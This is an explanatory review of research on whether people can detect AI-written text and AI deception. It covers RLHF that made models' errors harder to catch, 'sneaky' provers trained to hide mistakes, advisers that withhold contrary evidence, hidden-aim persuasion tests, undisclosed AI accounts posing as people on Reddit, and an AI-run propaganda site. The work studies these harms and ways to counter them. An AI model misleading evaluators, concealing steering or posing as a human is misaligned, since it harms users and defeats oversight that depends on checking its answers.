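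For later models, the best evidence comes from pairs of models that were given the same prompt in the Turing tests. The newer model did better in most of these pairs too, and a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred tries. But these models differ in training as well as size, so we can't tell from the tests which caused the difference. A single prompt may also suit one model better than another, which would make the weaker performer look less capable than it is. Williams and colleagues compared more models, but those models differed in how they produced their texts and how often they refused.

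The evidence therefore indicates that untrained readers were worse at telling human text from the largest GPT-3 model's output than from that of the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. It also suggests that later models can pass for human more easily in conversation when given suitable instructions. It doesn't show that detection has declined steadily since 2020, and these findings don't apply to readers who know the style of current models well.

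### Why this says little about recognising falsehood

Text from early models was often recognisable by its mistakes. Players in the boundary game most often said they stopped because a sentence defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one, and these three reasons were also the most reliable. Players who cited bad grammar did worse. A reader who noticed that a recipe said to whisk the eggs before cracking them could tell both that the recipe was wrong and that a machine had written it.

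As models stopped writing absurd sentences, judging whether a text was AI-written became more separate from judging whether it was true. Removing such sentences makes a text harder to recognise as AI-written, but it can also make the text more accurate. As AI-written text became harder to recognise, readers could therefore have ended up with more false beliefs, fewer, or about as many as before.

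People can be unable to tell that a text was written by AI and still recognise that it is false. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, 697 participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users, but they were good at recognising false tweets. According to Williams and colleagues, they scored 0.92 out of 1 when a person had written the false tweets and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether falsehoods become harder to recognise as models improve. Testing that requires having several models write text making the same false claims and asking readers whether the claims are true.

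## Are the errors and hidden aims of stronger models harder to catch?

Some kinds of training make a model's errors harder to catch, but it isn't clear that stronger models' errors generally are. In the best-known experiment, people accepted far more wrong answers after researchers trained a model to win approval, though critics later found serious flaws in part of that training. There is very little evidence on whether stronger models' hidden aims are harder to catch, because experiments on hidden aims have mostly used a single model or several models of about the same age.

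### What changes when a model gets better

A stronger model may make fewer errors, make more convincing errors, or be better at hiding an aim. Any of these can happen without the others, and each affects users differently.

Suppose people ask an older and a newer model the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model with more convincing errors |
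|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of those that users catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of those that users catch | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| All wrong answers caught | 50 of 100 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Wrong answers believed | 50 | 21 | 25 |

Users could catch 50% of an older model's errors but only 30% of a newer model's, even if no error had become more convincing. This would happen if the newer model erred mostly on hard questions, where people have always struggled to check the answer. A fall in the share of errors caught is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more misleading, unless researchers compare wrong answers to the same questions.

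Users believe fewer falsehoods with either version of the newer model. Even if they caught none of them, they would believe 30, versus 50 with the older model. This advantage could shrink if people trusted the newer model with more questions or more important ones.

A model that knows more facts and makes fewer errors may still steer users toward a hidden aim just as often, because how often it steers them depends on its instructions and training. If newer models also hide their aims better, more of that steering will work without users noticing.

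### More answers, including wrong ones

Models don't always give fewer wrong answers as they improve. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models dating from 2020 to 2023 in the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open scientific project) families. It treated size and post-training as signs of capability. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, such as shortening a conference schedule.

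The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant (not answering the question). Larger models and models with post-training were correct more often. But models with post-training also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers overall than models without it.

Users can easily see that a model has failed when it gives an avoidant reply, such as saying it can't add two 100-digit numbers. If a later model instead gives a plausible but wrong sum, someone has to check the answer to find the error.

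Zhou and colleagues also found that errors on easy questions persisted. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks, with no clear improvement on easy ones. They give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but might still fail when someone types "Add 3913 and 92". A user who has seen it do the harder sum has little reason to check the easier one.

In a separate study, people judged whether the models' answers were right and often missed errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, the models made some errors and people could not reliably spot them. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much.

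This is good evidence that users can't be expected to correct a model's errors. It is weaker evidence that a stronger model's errors are more convincing, since people may miss errors on difficult questions whichever model makes them. The models are also old. Zhou and colleagues have since collected dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call these examples anecdotal, and selected examples can't show how common the failures were.

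### Training a model to win approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a widely used post-training method. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

This process rewards answers that people approve of, which may not be true. If raters like a wrong answer because it cites a statistic, the model may learn to cite more statistics, real or invented.

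In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

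The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

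Thirty-five people hired online then judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
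|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. The relative increases were about 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues call this share of missed errors the false-positive rate, because the judge wrongly answers "correct".

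They calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions, as in the invented example, can't explain the increase.

#### Did people simply trust the model more?

People could have accepted more wrong answers because they had become less willing to reject anything. In that case, they should also have accepted many more right answers. The published figures allow a rough check for the general reward model. If half of the answers were right both before and after training, which is close to the model's actual accuracy, then:

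change in wrong answers accepted = 9.4 + 7.4 ≈ 17 points

change in right answers accepted = 9.4 − 7.4 = 2 points

Approval rose by 9.4 points and wrong judgments rose by 7.4 points. The rise in approval is smaller than the 23.5 points in the table partly because it covers all the questions. People accepted many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

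The judges' comments suggest why errors were harder to catch after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more relevant. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

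Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, they became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

#### Flaws in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading model rarely received enough of the passage to answer. The training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they couldn't distinguish a correct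 argument from one that merely sounded good.

A model in this position can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. When they gave a newer Llama model and the general reward model the full passages and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward model's scores also rose, so the Llama model no longer had to mislead anyone to earn a higher score.

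Part of that improvement came from the other changes. When the critics kept the newer model but brought back the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics reran only one of the three settings.

The programming result has held up better. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

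The original researchers reply in the same post that many companies also shorten texts during training. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice.

The critique doesn't cast doubt on the finding that readers, who had the full passage, accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. The experiment therefore shows that when training rewards persuasion but gives a model little chance to be right, the model can learn to make errors that people miss. It doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

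No one asked people to judge the wrong answers from the corrected rerun, either. If people had accepted 46.7% of them before the model's training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment, they would have been much worse at catching errors after training. But they would still have believed slightly fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 questions compared with about 24 before training.

### Easier to check when honest, harder when deceptive

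Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at OpenAI, using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check because the training didn't reward clear explanations.

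They then trained two models together. The larger one, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the *verifier*, estimated whether each solution was correct. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
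3. The sneaky prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The reward r(v, q) depended on two things. The first, v, was the verifier's score. The second, q, was 1 if the solution fitted the prover's role and 0 if it didn't. The rewards had to satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, the sneaky prover always received a lower reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, however convincing the correct one was. Under the second, it received a higher reward for hiding an error better from the verifier.

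Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, while the verifier became harder to fool. Unlike the verifier, people were not trained for the task, which may be why the sneaky prover got better at fooling them but not the verifier.

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions. The same training made its solutions easier for people to check when it was instructed to be correct and harder when it was instructed to deceive them. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct.

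Kirchner and colleagues trained the sneaky prover to deceive, so their results don't show that models learn to deceive as they become more capable. Hiding a mistake in a maths solution also differs from hiding whose interest a recommendation serves, because a reader with enough time can find the mistake by redoing the calculation, while slanted advice may contain no mistake at all.

### An adviser that may be arguing for the wrong answer

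In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to taking advice. A model read a science-fiction story and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who couldn't read the story had to decide whether to believe it. The model could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

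Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without an adviser and 78% of the time with one. Even an adviser that was wrong half the time helped on average, probably because the genuine quotations gave judges evidence they could rely on. But judges did much worse when the adviser argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

The researchers read all the cases in which judges chose wrongly. In 74% of those with a single adviser, the judge failed to get the adviser to reveal the key evidence. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out those that contradicted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed. In only 14% of the single-adviser errors was the judge simply too trusting.

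#### More persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. The judge's accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive. Selection helped advisers more when they argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because their ordinary training had already made them good at arguing for the right one.

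However, the judge in this part of the experiment was GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers found signs that people and models respond to different arguments. For example, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 differed widely in how well they persuaded model judges but persuaded people almost equally well.

A smaller test with human judges compared models of different strength. People followed GPT-4 Turbo more than they followed GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1. Judges' accuracy when the adviser was right and when it was wrong also differed less with the two weaker models. A large difference means that people tend to accept whatever the adviser argues. People therefore seem to have trusted the stronger model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, much as people in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues trusted chatbots more than human advisers.

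That comparison is only suggestive, because the judges answered different questions with the weaker models and had more practice by then. They also knew throughout that the adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer, which users of an ordinary chatbot have no particular reason to suspect.

Greater persuasiveness can help when models debate each other. When two models argued for opposite answers, human judges chose the right one 88% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose as the debaters became more persuasive. The single adviser could mislead people more easily because no opponent pointed out what it had omitted.

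### Hidden aims in newer models

Recent models seem to be at least as good as older ones at convincing people of falsehoods. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, three of the four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 to 14 for GPT-4o. The participants were different, so the models may not account for the whole increase. The most persuasive of the three also made the fewest false claims, so a more persuasive model doesn't necessarily make more errors for people to catch. The researchers didn't measure whether people were less likely to notice that the newer models were misleading them.

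For hidden objectives, the widest comparison is the book-choice experiment, in which Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences in persuasion between five models. All five were leading models of about the same age, so the experiment is a weak test of whether anything changes as models improve.

The book-choice experiment suggests a way to measure skill at concealment. When the models were told to hide their persuasion, people noticed it less often, but the models lost about 60% of their influence, measured as the increase in sponsored choices over simply showing the sponsored book first. A model more skilled at concealment would keep its influence while fewer people noticed. The experiment doesn't show whether newer models are getting closer to this.

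Models also differ in how willing they are to deceive, which complicates any such comparison. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, advisers that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded until the researchers changed their prompts. A newer model may deceive people less in a test because its developers trained it to refuse, even if it could deceive them very skilfully. Those refusals protect people who use that model every day, but they don't protect anyone from a company that trains its own model to promote its products.

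The trend in source identification can't settle the question either, because people who consult a chatbot already know that a machine is writing.

### What a proper test would look like

To find out whether hidden aims become harder to detect as models improve, researchers would need to give models from several generations the same task and the same hidden objective. For example, each model could advise people choosing between two savings accounts, with instructions to promote one chosen at random. The accounts would differ only in their fees, as in the investment experiment, so the researchers would know which was better for each person.

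The models should range from about the level of GPT-3.5 to the best available, ranked in advance on an independent benchmark. Release date is a poor substitute for this ranking because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones. Including several sizes from one model family would help separate the effect of size from that of changes in post-training.

Measuring false alarms would also require an honest version of each model, instructed to recommend whichever account suited the user. Both versions have to use the same model because people might find a newer model's style more trustworthy, whatever it recommends.

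Participants would answer the same questions in the same order. The researchers would first ask for general comments, to see who mentioned a hidden motive unprompted. They would then ask whether the adviser had favoured an account. Finally, they would ask everyone to guess which account it was and say who stood to gain.

The results could follow several patterns:

| As models improve | Promotion noticed | False alarms about honest advice | Likely explanation |
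|---|---|---|---|
| Detection gets harder | Falls | Unchanged | People find promotion harder to tell from honest advice |
| Trust grows | Falls | Falls | People are less willing to suspect any adviser, and d′ shows whether they also detect less |
| Detection gets easier | Rises | Unchanged | Newer models promote more openly, or people recognise their tactics |

The researchers would also have to record how strongly each model steered people. A model that barely mentions the promoted account will be hard to catch, but it will also have little influence. Comparing models at the same level of influence would distinguish skilful concealment from weak steering. The researchers would also need to count separately the conversations in which a model refused to promote the account, since leaving them out would hide a real difference between models.

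Such an experiment would have to be large. In the book-choice experiment, the share of people who noticed persuasion was 22.3% when it was open and 14.6% when it was concealed. An 80% chance of detecting the same fall between two models would require about 400 people per model, compared with about 80 per model in each condition of that experiment. Comparing each model with its own honest version would take about 650 people in each group if roughly one in ten raised a false alarm, because false alarms also vary by chance. Six models with two versions each would therefore require about 7,800 participants, nearly four times as many as in the book-choice experiment but far fewer than in the European news survey.

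## Do people detect AI deception outside experiments?

People sometimes detect AI deception outside experiments, but nobody knows how often. In the best-known case, AI-run accounts argued with people on a debate forum for four months, and the researchers running them reported that no user suspected AI. Most other evidence comes from cases that somebody caught, so it can show how people detect AI deception but not how much of it they miss.

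### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post replies there without disclosing that AI had written them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the public archive, which is smaller, with 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

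The researchers described their method in an unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model selected one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first predicted the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

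The accounts also lied about who they were, so users could have detected more than one deception. They posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal or professional identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. Forum users can rarely check such claims about a stranger.

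#### Did users notice?

The abstract states that users "never raised concerns" about AI authorship, but doesn't explain how the researchers looked for such concerns. The researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. Even if the statement is accurate, users who suspected a bot may have moved on without saying so, especially in a forum with extensive civility rules. The flag icon in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trip-planning experiment had the same weakness, because participants could be suspicious without clicking it.

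Some users may never have seen the comments. Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without notifying the account's owner. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote.

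The 137 deltas that the accounts received, according to The Decoder, are better evidence that people were fooled. Someone who gives a delta is publicly crediting a stranger with changing their mind, and probably doesn't believe that the stranger is a program with an invented life story.

It is less certain how persuasive the comments were. The abstract gives success rates of 17–18% for two versions of the system and 9% for a third, compared with 3% for human comments. But these rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum. If people deleted their posts more often when no reply had impressed them, the exclusion inflated the rates. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, although the comment total may include follow-up replies, which were less likely to earn a delta.

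#### Ethical objections

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. If they don't, the experiment may have made them suspect more human commenters of being bots.

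The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but initially defended publication, calling the risks to users minimal. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

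The claim that nobody noticed rests on one sentence in an anonymous abstract that never went through peer review. Jaidka and Ahmed can't confirm it because they studied only what the accounts wrote, not how people replied. Someone could still test it by comparing how often users accused these accounts of being bots with how often they accused human commenters on the same threads.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

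DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists, was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from partisan outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared articles from before and after the switch, using the 22,889 that the site published between April and November 2023.

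After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. The comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped sharply. The articles also dealt more with crime, guns and international news. Staffing, budget or other factors may have changed at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

To test whether readers thought less of the AI-written articles, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period. Readers found the site about equally credible in both cases, with a difference of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with their main claim. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

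This fits the near-tie between human and AI news in Stefkovics and Gere's European survey, but it doesn't show whether readers could identify propaganda or AI writing, because the researchers didn't test that. The two sets of articles also told different stories from different sources. Because the older articles were copies of published journalism, the results don't show how the model compares with a propagandist writing from scratch.

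Fact-checking individual articles would often have revealed little, because the model kept the facts and quotations of the original stories and changed their tone as instructed. Most of these articles probably served to make the site look genuine, so that its operators could plant a few invented stories. One invented story, about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

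The operators revealed what they were doing by publishing some of the model's notes along with its articles. According to one note, the article took a critical view of US support for the war, and according to another, it favoured Republicans and Trump. Readers of those articles could see that a model had written them and what slant it had been told to give them, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for advice never see its instructions.

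### The cases nobody caught

DC Weekly is known because its operators made careless mistakes that investigators followed up. A more recent site, The Wire, was even cruder. Large companies and political groups backed it, but it attracted almost no readers, and its source code helped expose it, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The company NewsGuard now tracks over 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. The increase could mean that there are more such sites, that NewsGuard has become better at finding them, or both.

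Researchers who study only detected cases face a *selection problem*. Suppose 1,000 false AI-written posts circulate, half of them crude and half skilful, and users flag 100 of the crude posts (20%) and 10 of the skilful ones (2%). Someone who studied only the flagged posts would find that 91% were crude and might conclude that AI misinformation is easy to spot, because they would not see the 890 posts that users missed.

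To calculate a detection rate, researchers need a separate record of which posts were false or AI-made, including those nobody flagged. They also need the false-alarm rate.

#### Posts flagged on X

The selection problem affects the largest study of AI misinformation in the field. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts published on the social network X between January 2023 and January 2025. Users had corrected each post through Community Notes, which displays a note only if people with different perspectives rate it as helpful. A language model read the notes and classified 6,024 posts (7.3%) as AI-generated because a note described them that way.

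The 7.3% is a share of the misinformation that users caught, and it probably undercounts AI-written text. A note about a fake photo often has to mention AI to explain what is wrong, while a note about a false written claim can just give the correct facts, even if a chatbot wrote the post. About 87% of the posts classified as AI-generated contained an image, video or animation. About 760 contained none, though some of those linked to media elsewhere.

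Drolsbach and colleagues also report that AI-generated misinformation was less believable than other misinformation. A language model, told that every post was misleading, rated 77% of the AI posts low on believability, compared with 62% of the others. This result is compatible with the experiments in which readers found false news from people and models about equally credible, because the ratings did not come from readers and most of the AI posts were visual. Users may also have flagged the least convincing fakes most often.

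Misleading AI-generated posts got about 16% more reposts than other misleading posts with similar content and authors. This doesn't show that more people believed them, since people may share a funny post knowing it is fake. Nearly a fifth of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, about twice the share among other misleading posts.

### Accusations in book reviews

Amazon reviews show what people say about AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) relies mainly on 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestsellers in eight categories. A language model identified 38 reviews (4.4%) that appeared to accuse a book of being AI-written. The rate was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

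These percentages don't measure how many readers were suspicious. Dibia collected mainly the critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews. Satisfied readers may also have suspected AI but not minded.

Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship at all. One dated from 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and probably meant a human ghostwriter. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

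| Main reason for the accusation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who doesn't seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's usual style | 1 |

Many of these complaints are about quality and can apply equally to human writers. Six accusations were about computer security exam guides, which are formulaic because they follow a published list of topics. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experts in Russell and colleagues' study associated AI with flawless grammar.

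Among reviews that strongly criticised a book's content as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was non-technical. Reading about AI may make readers more likely to suspect it, but more of the books about AI may also have been machine-written.

#### How many of the accusations were right?

Nobody knows which of the books contained AI-written text. Detection software can't determine this, because its accuracy depends heavily on how the text was produced. Dibia cites research on literary prose in which leading programs flagged 97% of the text from a model given ordinary prompts, but only 3% from a model trained further on a particular author's books.

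At least two accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019. Older books also give a rough false-alarm rate. Dibia's figures imply that about 223 critical reviews were of books published before 2023, and two of those reviews (0.9%) accused the book of being AI-written. For newer books, the accusation rate was about 35 in 640 (5.5%). If reviewers wrongly accused newer books as often as older ones, only about six of those 35 accusations would be false.

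That is probably too optimistic. Some reviews of older books were written before ChatGPT, and other reviewers may have checked the publication date. Newer books also differed in subject and publisher. The comparison suggests that the accusations weren't random, but it can't show how many were correct or how many AI-written books weren't suspected.

Some accusations had better support than others. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of them also cited evidence such as AI-generated pictures or an author they couldn't trace. One reviewer of a herb guide said the author didn't exist and the photos showed the wrong plants. Wrong photos are evidence that the book is unreliable, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

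### How deception comes to light

In these cases, people mostly uncovered deception through evidence that experiments leave out. The Zurich researchers confessed, DC Weekly published its model's notes, and The Wire left traces in its code. This fits Levine's account of how people discover most lies.

Experiments may therefore underestimate how much deception a community can eventually detect, because one person who spots a leaked instruction can warn everybody else. But a warning may come too late, as it did for the many people who had already shared the story about the yachts.

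People who talk privately with an AI adviser don't have the same protection, because usually only one person sees each reply. None of these field cases involved an adviser secretly steering its users, so almost all the evidence on how often people notice such steering comes from experiments.

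## What helps people notice, and does noticing protect them?

Some kinds of help make people less likely to believe or follow misleading AI content, but there is little evidence that they make people better at noticing it. Labels that named a chatbot's tactics and motive greatly reduced its influence on beliefs, but the researchers could make them only because they controlled the chatbot. In another experiment, simple alerts changed people's choices without making them more likely to report manipulation.

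### Warnings beforehand and corrections afterwards

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read a harmless text. In the second experiment, the misleading article cited invented experts and statistics. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

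The article influenced people about equally whether its byline named ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy, so telling readers that a machine had written it gave them no clear protection.

The researchers tested several kinds of help on people who saw the ChatGPT byline. One was ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Another was what psychologists call *inoculation*, a warning before the article that AI text can be biased or invented. The second experiment's longer warning also mentioned fake experts and statistics, which the article then used. A third was a correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory.

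The published test results allow a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence each kind of help removed. Removing 100% would return readers to the control group's level of agreement. The estimate assumes that the groups were the same size, which was approximately true.

| Help | Experiment | Influence removed | Clearly better than no help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 1 | 10% | No |
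| Advance warning | 1 | 11% | No |
| Longer advance warning | 2 | 30% | No |
| Correction | 2 | 43% | Yes |
| Longer warning and correction | 2 | 76% | Yes |

Both warnings lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but neither clearly reduced the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in its argument about tax, even if they distrusted AI in general.

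The correction didn't differ significantly from the longer warning, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting people works better than warning them. The paper also says that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but a safer claim is that the remaining quarter was too small to distinguish from zero.

The correction may have worked partly by giving people arguments against the theory. The seven statements measured opinions about a disputed theory, and criticisms of it could change the opinion of someone who had read no falsehoods. The researchers didn't test an accurate AI article, so the warnings might make people reject accurate information too.

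Warnings that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques have a better record. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which such warnings improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But they also cite five studies by Pennycook and colleagues, with 7,286 participants, in which learning about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but didn't make them better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

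### Learning to recognise AI text

Practice can help people recognise AI writing, but the gains vary. After training, evaluators did only slightly better than chance at identifying GPT-3's text. Students in the game by Dugan and colleagues improved if they had a guide and an incentive.

How well such a skill carries over to a new model probably depends on how closely the model's writing resembles that of earlier models. Four of the five experts whom Russell and colleagues selected still recognised most articles by the newer o1-pro, but the fifth, who relied on informal language as a sign of a human writer, did not. These experts had learned from their daily work, so their results don't show how well skills taught in a short course would carry over. A guide to the absurd or contradictory sentences of early models would presumably be little use against a model that rarely writes them.

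Even if readers could always identify the source of an article, that might not protect them much. Spearing and colleagues told people three times that ChatGPT had written an article, and the article still influenced them.

### Alerts during a conversation

Users may need help at the moment an AI adviser steers them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this kind of help in the Paris hotels experiment, in which participants also researched a work presentation. They built a program called AI Watchdog that checks each reply for five dark patterns. It appears as an animated dog beside the chat and barks when a reply appears to contain one.

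The researchers divided the 150 participants into five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing about dark patterns before the conversation, and one of these also wrote an example. Two other groups got alerts from the dog during the conversation, each with the name of the suspected pattern and a prompt to reflect. One of these groups could dismiss the alerts, and the other had to type a reply before continuing.

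| Help | Dark patterns flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median participant in every group flagged nothing, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they flagged. Alerts that users could dismiss were the only help that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering, by 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10 points. The reduction was especially large for hotels, where half of the people without help chose the lower-rated, more expensive option, compared with 13% of those who got these alerts.

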